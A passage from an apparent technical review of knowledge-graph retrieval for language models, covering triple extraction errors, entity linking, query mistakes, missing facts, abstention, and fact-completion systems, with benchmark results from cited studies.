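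*Less is More* (2025) argues that graph retrieval is no better than text retrieval if mentions of the same entity are never merged. Each triple comes from one passage, so if two passages mention the same person and those mentions stay separate, no path can connect the passages. But exact matching connects passages that use identical names, so in practice the loss depends on how consistently the documents name things.

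### Restoring the source text

When triples lose context, retrieving the sentences they came from can help. *Knowledge Management for Automobile Failure Analysis Using Graph RAG* (Ojima, Sakaji and colleagues, 2024) tested this with truck failure reports from Isuzu. Older text-mining software had built the graph, and GPT-4o answered 43 questions about clutch problems. Adding source sentences to the retrieved subgraph raised scores by an average of 8.18%.

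That is a relative gain in ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. The score on the simplest version of ROUGE rose from 0.405 to 0.425. GPT-4 had written the reference answers from the same failure reports, so a system shown sentences from those reports could score higher without answering more accurately. The sentences alone did about as well as the subgraph alone, and using both gave the best results.

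Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG*, found a larger gain in correct answers. For each retrieved triple, their system, TCR-QF, looks up the documents that mention its two entities and attaches the sentence closest in meaning to the triple. For the false triple about Einstein, this would probably be the sentence saying that he did not win the prize for relativity, which would expose the mistake.

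The table gives exact-match scores with GPT-4o mini on 1,200 questions from each set.

| Material in the prompt | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Triples found by ToG | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Triples with restored sentences | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 48.5% | 49.5% |

Restoring sentences added seven to eight points and brought ToG level with GraphRAG, which also retrieves text. The full TCR-QF system, which also adds missing facts to the graph, reached 59.8% and 55.8%. Huang and colleagues didn't match prompt lengths or separate wrong answers from abstentions, so some of the gain may come from the extra material. Still, keeping the source of every triple takes few resources, and it lets a reader or a model check what the triple left out.

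### Correct answers that rest on errors

*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) describes a system that traces each answer to the words in its sources. DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracts triples and quotes the text that supports each part of them, and other software finds the exact position of each quotation. The model then translates the question into a database query. The query result is the answer, so the trace shows which facts produced it, which a log of the triples in a prompt does not.

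The trace takes the form of a short formula. Sources give two names for Lippmann's birthplace, Bonnevoie and Hollerich. Let $t_1$ be the triple linking Curie to Lippmann. Let $t_2$ and $t_3$ lead from Lippmann to Luxembourg through Bonnevoie, and $t_4$ and $t_5$ through Hollerich. The trace for "Luxembourg" is

$$t_1 \otimes \big((t_2 \otimes t_3) \oplus (t_4 \otimes t_5)\big)$$

Here $\otimes$ joins facts that the query used together, and $\oplus$ separates alternative routes to the answer. The Hollerich route still supports the answer if $t_2$ is false, but neither route does if $t_1$ is false.

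The researchers examined 400 questions, half from 2WikiMultiHopQA and half from MuSiQue, and found that some correct answers came from errors. For example, the system correctly answered that the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from India, but the source described the film, not the director, as Indian. The same extraction error would give a wrong answer for an Indian film whose director came from another country.

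Another question was when Aldobrandino's father was born. The graph contained both the father and his birth date, but under two different identifiers, so the query found nothing. To a user, the date would seem to be missing from the graph.

Of the 400 queries, 398 ran and 327 returned an answer. MuSiQue was much harder, with 66 of its 200 questions getting no answer. This is a poor result given that the researchers built each graph from only the passages needed for the question and showed the model the expected answer and the supporting reasoning. They describe individual errors without counting them, so the study doesn't show how often a correct answer rests on a faulty triple.

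### Checking the graph

A builder can start by having people compare a random sample of triples with their sources. Reviewers should check the direction of each relation and whether a missing date, condition or "not" changes the meaning. *TripleGrader* suggests grading triples on a scale, such as 0 to 10, because many are partly right. If 5 of 200 sampled triples are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 6%. Reviewers can estimate omissions by listing the important facts in a few passages and looking for them in the graph.

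A language model can check more triples than people can, but its agreement with people needs careful reading. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) had three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the evidence supported 1,000 triples. Gemini agreed with the human majority 97.7% of the time. Most of the triples were sound, though, so a checker that approved nearly everything would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

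$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.798, which implies that chance alone would produce about 89% agreement. This kappa is still good, since pairs of human reviewers had kappas of only 0.62 to 0.69. If Gemini and the human majority approved similar shares of the triples, the same figures imply that the evidence supported roughly 94% of them.

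Naming errors need a separate test because a triple can match its source and still be attached to the wrong entity. Meher and Domeniconi used software to group similar names of the same type, then had an expert correct the groups. A group of three names for one road counts as two duplicates. Matching by spelling will miss pairs such as "Marie Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska", so a builder should add known aliases.

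A builder can look for merged entities by searching for people with two birth dates or two birthplaces. Some matches will be false alarms, as with Lippmann, but a reviewer can check them quickly.

### Linking to the wrong entity

Even with a perfect graph, a system can give a wrong answer if it looks up the wrong entity. For example, Wikidata has two entities labelled "Barack Obama", and one is a painting of him. The name in a question may also differ from the one in the graph. In an example from *CypherBench* (Feng, Papicchio and Rahman, 2024), a model searched for "Atlantic", but the graph had only "Atlantic Ocean".

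Matching a name to the wrong entity is more dangerous than finding no match, because the system can detect an empty result, but a wrong match retrieves true facts about the wrong thing. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (Hou, Zhang and Meng, 2025) describes a system that linked "Sony" to Sony Music. If the question were where Sony has its headquarters, the system would retrieve New York instead of Tokyo. The model could report that fact faithfully and still give a false answer. The error would pass both a check of the answer against the retrieved evidence and a check of whether the triple is true. Only comparing the linked entity with the question would reveal it.

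For *GETT-QA*, an early system, Banerjee, Nair and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a small language model, to turn questions into Wikidata queries. The software found up to six possible entities for each name in the query and three possible relations for each relation, so a query with one of each could have 18 versions. It ran them in order and accepted the first that returned anything, which meant it could accept a version with the wrong entity or relation before reaching the correct one.

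On LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikidata, one system's candidates included the correct entities and relations for only 41% of questions. The system answered more than 95% of those questions correctly. These correct answers make up about 39% of all questions, close to the system's overall score of 40%, so nearly all of its failures began with linking, the step that matches a question to entities and relations in the graph.

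Counting questions were the most common type among the wrong answers. If the software linked a name to the wrong entity and no facts matched, the database returned a count of zero. The software accepted this false count as the answer when it should have kept searching or abstained.

### Choosing relations and writing queries

A system can find the right entity and still retrieve the wrong fact, because it also has to choose the right relation. Wikidata has at least six relations for when something began, including its inception, official opening and first performance. A system can also choose a relation that only looks relevant. *Mindful-RAG* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis. The system chose the relation for his place of birth, so the fact it retrieved was true but didn't answer the question.

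Some systems have a language model write a database query, and the model can combine the right entities and relations incorrectly. Feng and colleagues asked for the newest subsidiary of the Coca-Cola Company. The graph links each subsidiary to its parent, but the model's query put Coca-Cola in the subsidiary's place and so looked for companies that own Coca-Cola.

Checking entity types catches some reversals, such as one that lists a film as a person's director. It can't catch a reversal when both entities have the same type, as with two companies or two scientists. For example, a reversed version of the Curie query would look for people whose adviser was Marie Curie, find Irène, who was born in Paris, and return France.

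A query can also count the wrong set of things. In an example from *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), an answer correctly named Delaware but gave the count for one company (2,415) instead of the whole collection (62,504). On that type of question, the graph system passed 6 of 15 attempts, while a system that queried an ordinary database passed all 15.

Errors in a query may not affect the answer. In another case from El Amrani and Galárraga, the question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The system correctly answered 1986, but its query never checked that Acornsoft had published the game. The model had seen the benchmark's reasoning, which may be why it looked up Acornsoft.

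### Two sets of error categories

CypherBench tests how well models write queries for 11 graphs based on Wikidata. Two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, got 61.6% and 60.2% of its 2,488 test questions right. About 95% of GPT-4o's queries ran, so roughly 35% of all its queries ran without an error message but returned the wrong result.

Not all of these errors would lead to false answers. For example, Claude scored almost zero on questions that asked for a sorted list because the benchmark rejected results with an extra column. However, the questions kept names almost exactly as they appear in the graph, so matching them to the graph was easier than it would be with real users.

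Feng and colleagues sorted 50 failures from GPT-4o and 50 from Llama 3.1 8B into ten categories. Common categories for both models included reversed relations, wrong entity names and valid queries that didn't match the question.

Agrawal and colleagues studied about 435 failures on WebQSP questions by StructGPT, a graph retrieval system running on GPT-3.5. They reviewed a tenth by hand and used a language model to help classify the rest into eight categories, but they don't report how common each category was. The table groups both sets of categories by step, though some could fit in more than one row.

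| Step | CypherBench | Mindful-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Query doesn't match the question | Misread context; ambiguous question or data |
| Finding the entity | Wrong entity name | – |
| Choosing types and relations | Wrong type of entity, relation or property; type or link that the graph doesn't allow | Wrong relation |
| Writing the query | Reversed relation; wrong filter; wrong grouping; invalid syntax | Missed constraint |
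| Returning the answer | Wrong output; duplicates handled wrongly | Too narrow or wrong time; internal code returned as the answer; request for more information ignored; correct answer scored as wrong |

The time errors show how a true fact can lead to a false answer. When asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, StructGPT chose Sue Douglas, the first spouse on the list, instead of his current wife, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The last Mindful-RAG category covers correct answers marked wrong because of their format. For example, StructGPT gave the correct years for the Orioles' World Series appearances, but the gold answers had the form "1983 World Series".

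Agrawal and colleagues then changed the prompts to have the model first identify what the question was asking and later check its answer against this. They report 84% Hits@1 on WebQSP, compared with 72.6% for StructGPT. They designed the prompts after studying errors on the same questions, so the gain might be smaller on other questions. Many of WebQSP's gold answers are also wrong.

### What newer models have improved

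Language models can now link names without special training for each kind of text. DeepEL, the system that Hou and colleagues tested, has a language model describe each name in its context. BLINK, an older linking program, uses the text and the description to find up to ten candidates, and the language model chooses one or none. The model then checks whether its choices for the sentence make sense together.

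Across ten sets of texts, DeepEL with GPT-4 averaged an F1 of 0.825, compared with 0.770 for BLINK alone. The gain came almost entirely from six sets chosen to test unfamiliar material, where the averages were 0.818 and 0.729. On the other four sets, the two averages were nearly equal, and REL, another older program, did better than both. DeepEL also depends on a strong language model, since with GPT-3.5 it averaged only 0.730, below BLINK alone.

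Hou and colleagues attribute some of DeepEL's errors to faulty gold answers, but not always convincingly. For the name "Stefani", they say that DeepEL's choice of Gwen Stefani is clearly better than the gold answer, Lady Gaga. But Lady Gaga's real first name is Stefani, so the gold answer may be right.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and there is less evidence on linking alone for the strongest 2026 models. Query writing has been tested more recently. Sarabadani and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's queries returned the right results 91% of the time on biomedical graphs. When Ojima and colleagues asked GPT-4o to query a graph built by older software, it succeeded for only 10 of 43 questions. These studies used different graphs and questions, so the model accounts for only part of the difference.

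Checking a search plan before running it also helps. *GraphRunner* (2025) has a model plan its whole route through the graph and checks the plan before following it. Compared with a system that plans one step at a time, this cut errors from invented reasoning steps or answers by nearly half, but other reasoning errors by only 12%. This fits the examples above, since software can reject a relation that doesn't exist but can't easily detect when a valid one, such as Andy Murray's place of birth, answers the wrong question.

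### Checking the match between question and graph

A builder should report linking accuracy separately from answer accuracy. Measuring it requires realistic questions that include nicknames and misspellings, with the correct entities and relations marked by a person. The builder should count wrong links separately from missing ones, because a wrong link is more likely to produce a confident false answer. The builder should also report how often the correct entity came first in the list of candidates and how often it was on the list at all. If it is usually on the list but not first, the ranking needs improvement, and if it is often absent, the search for candidates does.

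The next step is to rerun the same questions with the correct entities supplied, then with the correct relations as well. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right, 75 with the correct entities, and 80 with the correct relations too. Entity linking then accounts for 15 of the 40 failures and relation matching for another 5. The remaining 20 have other causes, such as badly written queries, facts missing from the graph, or a model that misreads correct facts. Wrong answers and abstentions should be counted separately in each run, because better linking may turn abstentions into right answers without reducing the number of wrong ones.

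## What happens when the graph lacks the needed fact

Marie Curie's doctoral adviser was Gabriel Lippmann. If a system is asked where her adviser was born and the graph has no birthplace for Lippmann, the system should look elsewhere or abstain, but it may answer "France" instead.

Graph retrieval systems get fewer questions right when facts are missing, but in the main tests they still did better than the same systems without retrieval. It is less certain that they give fewer false answers, because most of these tests don't count false answers and abstentions separately. Studies of text retrieval suggest that incomplete material can lead a model to answer when it should abstain.

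### Why common benchmarks hide missing facts

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, point out that WebQSP and CWQ contain only questions that Freebase can answer. Their builders kept a question only if a database query returned an answer. A system can therefore score well on them and still fail with real users, who don't know what the graph contains. Gaps are common, both in curated graphs and in graphs that lost facts during extraction.

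Researchers can simulate missing facts by deleting triples from a graph and asking the same questions again. A good system should infer a deleted fact if the remaining triples imply it, and abstain or look elsewhere if nothing in the graph supports an answer.

### Random deletions and broken paths

Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested RoG, ToG and G-Retriever on WebQSP and CWQ after deleting 5%, 10% or 20% of the triples at random. In a separate test, they removed one triple from one of the shortest paths from the question's entity to the answer. Accuracy in the table is the average share of a question's gold answers that appear anywhere in the output.

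| System and question set | Full graph | 20% deleted at random | One path broken | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 76.75 | 72.15 | 65.43 | 50.46 |
| ToG, WebQSP | 44.19 | 41.61 | 38.25 | 34.63 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.43 | 50.88 | 49.36 | 29.72 |
| RoG, CWQ | 57.49 | 53.23 | 52.95 | 35.40 |
| ToG, CWQ | 48.94 | 46.14 | 44.56 | 34.39 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.39 | 33.78 | 33.56 | 14.86 |

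Random deletion does limited harm partly because it misses many of the facts that the questions need. When 20% of triples are deleted, a single triple has an 80% chance of remaining, and a path of two triples has a 64% chance. Breaking the path needed for every question lowered RoG's score on WebQSP by about 11 points, compared with fewer than 5 for random deletion.

Even with a broken path, all three systems did better than without retrieval. On WebQSP, RoG kept 57% of the accuracy it had gained from the graph, G-Retriever kept 83% and ToG kept 38%. But when one path is broken, others in the graph may still lead to the answer. In other cases, as the researchers acknowledge, the remaining triples may not imply the deleted fact, so reasoning over the graph could not recover it.

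These systems use old models, and newer ones answer more questions correctly without a graph. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, report that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 80.7% of WebQSP questions correctly with no graph. By a similar measure, RoG scored 86.6% with the full graph and 78.1% with a broken path. On CWQ, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% with no graph, while RoG scored 61.8% with the full graph. The scoring rules differ, so the comparison is rough, but an incomplete graph of well-known facts may add little to a current model's accuracy.

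### Missing a path that is still there

After Zhou and colleagues deleted Justin Bieber's nationality from the graph, all three systems missed the remaining path from his birthplace to Canada. RoG's answer, "London", was true but didn't name a country, and a reader could take it to mean the city in England.

The systems failed in similar ways on other questions. The graph still listed the time zone of Bauchi, a Nigerian state, after Nigeria's own time zone was deleted, and it still included the location of the University of Oregon's campus, Eugene, after the university's city was deleted. The researchers suggest that the systems rely on familiar retrieval patterns and don't search for another route when those fail.

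Some alternative routes can lead to wrong answers, though. The study also counts a path through Stratford, the Canadian city where Bieber lived, as a reasonable way to find his country of birth. The same reasoning would place Lippmann's birth in France, because he lived in Paris. A system that is better at finding other routes could therefore make more of these errors.

### Facts that the graph still implies

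In their 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called BRINK, which removes only facts that the rest of the graph should imply. Software first searches the graph for rules. One rule might state that if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X and Y are siblings. The confidence of a rule is the share of cases meeting its conditions in which its conclusion is also in the graph:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases where the conditions and the conclusion hold}}{\text{cases where the conditions hold}}$$

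The researchers deleted triples that such rules predict but kept the triples needed to infer them. GPT-4 then wrote questions about the deleted facts. The researchers did this for a small artificial graph of family relations, a subset of Freebase, and a Wikidata graph with over 20 million triples.

They also replaced entity names with random numbers, as in "Who is 139's brother?", so that models couldn't answer from memory. When they restored the names, scores rose substantially, which suggests that the models then relied on memory as well as on the graph.

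Most of the six systems tested did noticeably worse without the direct triples. Under a lenient scoring rule, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 69.5% to 63.0% for RoG and from 57.6% to 45.3% for PoG. RoG and GNN-RAG, which the researchers trained on BRINK questions, were better at recovering the deleted answers than systems without such training. The systems used old language models, mainly Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

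A missing fact can also make an answer incomplete without making it false. Many BRINK questions have several correct answers, and the deletion removes the triple that supports one of them. Zhou and colleagues tested Generate-on-Graph (GoG), a system that lets the language model supply missing facts, on the family graph. GoG found at least one correct answer for 60% of questions with the complete graph and 58% with the incomplete one. But among these successes, the share that included the answer affected by the deletion fell from 96% to 28%. A user who asked for all of someone's brothers could get a list of correct names with one brother missing.

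Other failures produced plainly false answers. One question asked for the source of an estimate of the number of mortgages in New York City. The graph contained the US Department of Housing and Urban Development as the source for Manhattan, but the system retrieved a path from New York City to Pace University and answered with the university. About 70% of failures across systems and graphs were retrieval failures like this, where the model received no path supporting the right answer. In the other 30%, the model had such a path and still answered wrongly.

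BRINK is flawed as a test of hallucination because some of its inferences are only plausible guesses. The researchers accepted rules with a confidence as low as 0.3. In one example, the system is supposed to conclude that Nokia's Lumia 610 phone belongs to the "Nokia Rise" series because the Lumia 620, which followed it, does. A later phone could easily belong to a different series, so a system could reasonably abstain, but it would earn no credit.

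As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o the necessary triples and the rule, and it gave the expected answer 90% to 94% of the time. This shows that a model can apply the rules when told to, but the rules may still not be reliable enough for a real system to use.

### Which missing facts do the most damage

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, compared four kinds of deletion on the same 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k. Each question came with a small supporting subgraph. The main test removed about 30% of its triples, or fewer if there weren't enough of the chosen kind:

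- Random deletion took triples from anywhere in the subgraph.
- Question-side deletion took triples that touched the question's entity but not an answer. For the Curie question, this could remove her marriage or her link to Lippmann.
- Relation deletion started with the most common relation in the subgraph.
- Answer-side deletion took triples that touched an answer or were one hop away, starting with the closest. This could remove the triple linking Bonnevoie to Luxembourg.

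The table shows six of the thirteen systems. A negative loss means the score rose. ToG and GoG ran on Qwen2.5-7B. The last three rows show language models that received the subgraph directly in the prompt.

| System | F1 with full subgraph | Loss, random | Loss, question side | Loss, relation | Loss, answer side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |
| ToG | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
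| GoG | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 15.8 |

Answer-side deletion lowered every system's score the most, by between 10.3 and 21.3 points. Question-side deletion lowered the scores of systems that use language models by at most 4.2 points, and two of them improved slightly. NSM, a smaller model trained to answer questions from graphs, improved by 24 points, probably because the deletion removed distracting triples.

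The effect also depended on how many answers a question had and how large its subgraph was. These results are averages for the four language models that received the subgraph directly.

| Group | F1 with full subgraph | Loss, random | Loss, answer side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90.8 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Several answers | 54.5 | 10.4 | 30.2 |
| Small subgraph | 80.5 | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| Medium subgraph | 87.0 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
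| Large subgraph | 89.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

Questions with several answers were affected most, perhaps because each answer can depend on a different triple. Larger subgraphs helped somewhat, possibly because they contain more than one route to the answer. Someone with limited time to maintain a graph should therefore start with facts people ask for, such as birthplaces or drug doses, before adding more background about well-covered entities.

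The losses stayed about the same when Wang and colleagues accepted answers with the same meaning but different wording, so strict matching doesn't explain them. But F1 falls both when a system omits an answer and when it invents one, so the study doesn't show how many of the lost points came from hallucination. It also has no condition without a graph (even the language models tested on their own received the subgraph), so the results can't show when a partial graph is worse than none.

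### Can partial evidence be worse than none?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, come closer to answering this, although they tested text retrieval. They call retrieved material sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the material sufficient. The material doesn't have to be true, so an answer based on sufficient material isn't necessarily correct.

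Models abstained less often when they had retrieved material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it, Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval should cause some of this drop. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, where abstaining is reasonable without current information.

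Answering more often is a problem only if too many of the extra answers are false. The researchers had people label the material for 115 difficult questions as sufficient (63 questions) or insufficient (52). The table gives the percentage of each kind of response.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
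|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Claude was wrong more than ten times as often when the material was insufficient, while GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed. The insufficient group had only 52 questions, so each model's error rate there has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points. The table also lacks results for the same questions without retrieval, so it can't show whether the models would have done better without it.

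*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's summary of the study, reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no retrieved material and 66.1% with insufficient material. But the 10.2% appears to cover all the questions, while the 66.1% appears to cover only those whose material was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the figures don't show that the material caused the whole increase.

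Mistral 7B, a small model, was tested on the same 500 questions with and without retrieval. On MuSiQue, retrieval raised its right answers from 6.6% to 28.8% and lowered its wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%. Abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Retrieval reduced wrong answers overall, even though the retrieved material was insufficient for more than half the questions in each set.

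### Reconciling the results

Whether incomplete retrieval reduces false answers depends on how often the model is wrong alone and how often the retrieved material is sufficient. Let $w_0$ be the share of questions that the model answers wrongly without retrieval. Let $w_s$ be its error rate with sufficient material, $w_i$ its error rate with insufficient material, and $s$ the share of questions with sufficient material. If $w_i$ is greater than $w_s$, retrieval reduces the number of false answers when

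$$s > \frac{w_i - w_0}{w_i - w_s}$$

Claude's rate of false answers is 3.2% when the retrieved material is sufficient ($w_s$) and 36.5% when it is insufficient ($w_i$). If Claude gave false answers to 30% of questions without retrieval, retrieval would reduce that rate as long as the material was sufficient for more than about 20% of questions. If Claude abstained more and gave false answers to 10% without retrieval, the material would have to be sufficient for more than about 80%. These estimates assume that $w_s$ and $w_i$ stay the same as coverage changes, and rates measured on text may not carry over to graphs.

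The calculation suggests why the findings are compatible. The systems Zhou and colleagues tested missed many answers without retrieval, so even a damaged graph could supply some of them. If those systems seldom abstained, the damaged graph probably reduced false answers too. A model that abstains when unsure has fewer false answers to remove, and related but incomplete facts could prompt it to guess. Its accuracy and its number of false answers could then both rise.

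Lathkar makes the stronger claim that one correct fact from a longer chain makes confident false answers more common. The main evidence is the small rise in how well a confident tone predicted that a graph system would do better. That score doesn't count false answers, so it can't show that they became more common.

The rise also did not appear in several other tests. One added fact slightly lowered the score on two-hop questions, from 0.682 to 0.676, and on four-hop questions, from 0.672 to 0.649, though the paper describes a weaker "spike" at four hops. Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise after one fact, while Claude Haiku's score peaked after two. When the prompt contained the added fact but no retrieved passages, the score was close to chance.

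Lathkar also tested an instruction that told the model how many of the facts it had and asked it to express uncertainty about the rest. The paper reports that the score fell from 0.656 to 0.538, but the higher score came from Claude Sonnet and the lower from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.564 without the instruction, so the instruction may have had little effect.

The danger is plausible because a model given the name of Curie's adviser can produce a more convincing wrong answer about where the adviser was born than a model without the name. To test this directly, researchers could ask the same questions with no graph, with part of the necessary path and with the whole path, then count the right answers, false answers and abstentions in each case. None of these studies did this with a graph.

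### Abstaining when the evidence is insufficient

The most cautious remedy is to check whether the retrieved facts are sufficient before the model answers. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the material was sufficient to answer each of 115 questions, and it agreed with the human labels on 93% of them. The check doesn't require the correct answer, so a system can run it on real questions.

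A model that abstained whenever the retrieved material was insufficient would lose many right answers. In the study's larger tests, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient material. Sometimes they could answer without the material, and sometimes it supplied the one link they lacked. They could also guess correctly when a question had only two possible answers.

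The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model used both to predict whether an answer was false, and the system abstained when the risk was above a chosen limit. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right was up to 10 percentage points higher than with confidence alone, depending on the model, the questions and the limit. The combination made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue. An organisation could set a stricter limit for medical questions than for trivia.

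Training a model to abstain was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, and in 400 of them, where the material was insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know." On MuSiQue, the trained model abstained on only 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Making the same change to 400 randomly chosen examples had a similar effect. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model less likely to abstain even when the training data includes examples of abstaining.

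Graphs make some gaps easier to detect than text does. If a database query for Lippmann's birthplace returns nothing, ordinary software can detect the empty result and decline to answer without calling the language model. This doesn't work for a system that retrieves everything near an entity, because it will nearly always return something, such as Lippmann's Nobel Prize.

### Filling the gap

A system can also try to supply the missing fact. In the Lippmann example, it has three places to look:

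- It can search text or the web for a passage that gives his birthplace, then add the fact along with its source.
- It can ask the language model, as GoG does. The model may remember the right place or invent one.
- It can predict the place from patterns in the rest of the graph, as Explore-over-Graph (XoG) does.

On BRINK's Freebase questions, the share for which GoG gave at least one correct answer fell from 46% to 20% once the direct triples were removed. That test was especially hard for GoG because the random numbers prevented the model from recalling facts about named entities. In MissDiag, the names were available, but GoG still lost 19.8 points from answer-side deletion. ToG and PoG, which don't generate missing facts, lost 11.4 and 11.6 points with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model is small, and a larger one might remember more of the deleted facts.

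XoG tries to reduce this dependence on memory. It starts by working out which relations an entity is likely to have, based on other entities of the same type. If $t$ is the entity's type and $F[t,j]$ is the number of times entities of that type have relation $j$, the score for the relation is

$$\psi(j) = \frac{F[t,j]}{\sum_k F[t,k]}$$

Place of birth would score well for a person because many people in the graph have one. The language model picks the relations that suit the question. XoG then applies link prediction, which represents entities and relations as lists of numbers and uses them to score how likely a triple is to be true. XoG ranks possible birthplaces for Lippmann by this score. If the list is long, a small language model filters it, and the main model chooses from what remains.

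To test XoG, El Khatib and Difallah deleted between 20% and 80% of the triples on the path to each answer, along with any other relations between the same pairs of entities. They trained the link predictor only on the remaining triples. With incomplete graphs, XoG scored higher than comparable methods that had no training on graph questions, and it used up to 33% fewer tokens than a closely related system. Its advantage was small when the graph was complete.

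Link prediction is still a guess and can be wrong about unusual cases. Lippmann's French nationality and career in Paris could lead XoG to rank French cities above Bonnevoie. The main model also receives the candidates' names, so it may still choose from memory. XoG's tests measure correct answers, so they don't show how often it gives a false answer when it should have abstained because a fact was missing.

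### Correct facts with no source

Searching text gives a person a passage to check for each added fact, which seems safer. However, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) found in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* that a lack of supporting text is a poor guide to whether a fact is true. They deleted triples from the graphs for WebQSP and CWQ, then examined the facts that systems proposed as replacements. Because they knew which triples they had deleted, they could check separately whether a proposed fact was correct and whether any passage supported it.

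Between 76% and 96% of the correct facts had no supporting passage in the study's collection of Wikipedia text. A more thorough search of the collection found real support for only 4% to 14% of them. Freebase contains many facts that articles rarely state in one place, such as database codes and details about obscure people. Other facts are spread over several sentences or documents. A web search might still find sources that verify some of these facts.

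The study also tested TGComplete, a system that adds a fact only if retrieved text supports it. It searches for a passage, extracts a possible fact, and has a language model judge whether the passage states it. It then combines that verdict, $s_{\text{llm}}$, with a score for how many articles mention both entities, $s_{\text{multi}}$:

$$s = 0.35\,s_{\text{multi}} + 0.65\,s_{\text{llm}}$$

TGComplete accepts the fact if $s$ is at least 0.5 and the fact doesn't conflict with the graph. The model's verdict counts as 1 for "yes", 0.6 for "uncertain" and 0 for "no". Under these weights, "yes" always meets the threshold and "no" never does, so the number of articles that mention both entities matters only when the model is uncertain. A mistaken "yes" can therefore lead TGComplete to accept a false fact, although a separate check catches some conflicts, such as a second date of birth.

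Only 15% to 21% of the facts that TGComplete added matched a deleted triple, compared with 3% to 14% for GoG. Some of the unmatched facts may still have been true, because the comparison was strict and a system could add true facts that weren't among the deleted triples. But the low rates are a reason not to rely on either system's additions. TGComplete also filtered out correct facts, which made up 24% to 50% of those it rejected.

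The two systems answered correctly at similar rates, with no statistically significant difference in any of four tests. Of the correct answers, 95% to 97% didn't depend on any added fact that lacked textual support, which helps explain the similar rates. A high answer score is therefore poor evidence that the facts a system added were true, and any false ones could still cause errors if the system kept them for later questions.

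According to Kang and colleagues, TGComplete suits uses where someone must be able to check each fact, while GoG recovers more facts but leaves more of them without a source. With either method, the system should store added facts separately from the original graph and record whether each came from a passage, the model's memory or a prediction. If it saves a guessed birthplace for Lippmann as an ordinary triple, a later answer could repeat the guess and appear to have evidence for it.

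## What happens when the retrieved facts are wrong or irrelevant

A search can return false, outdated or irrelevant facts. Irrelevant facts seem to do little harm if the prompt also contains the facts needed for the answer. False facts can do a lot of harm even when they are rare, because a single one can determine the answer.

### What a good system should do

| Kind of fact | Example | What the system should do |
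|---|---|---|
| False | Gabriel Lippmann, place of birth, Paris | Compare it with other sources and report any disagreement |
| Outdated | Peru, president, Ollanta Humala | Check its dates, then look for a newer fact or give the date with the answer |
| True but irrelevant | Gabriel Lippmann, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics | Ignore it when asked where he was born, and abstain if nothing else helps |
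| In conflict with the model's memory | Bonnevoie, country, Luxembourg, when the model remembers that Lippmann was born in France | Prefer whichever claim has the better or more recent source |

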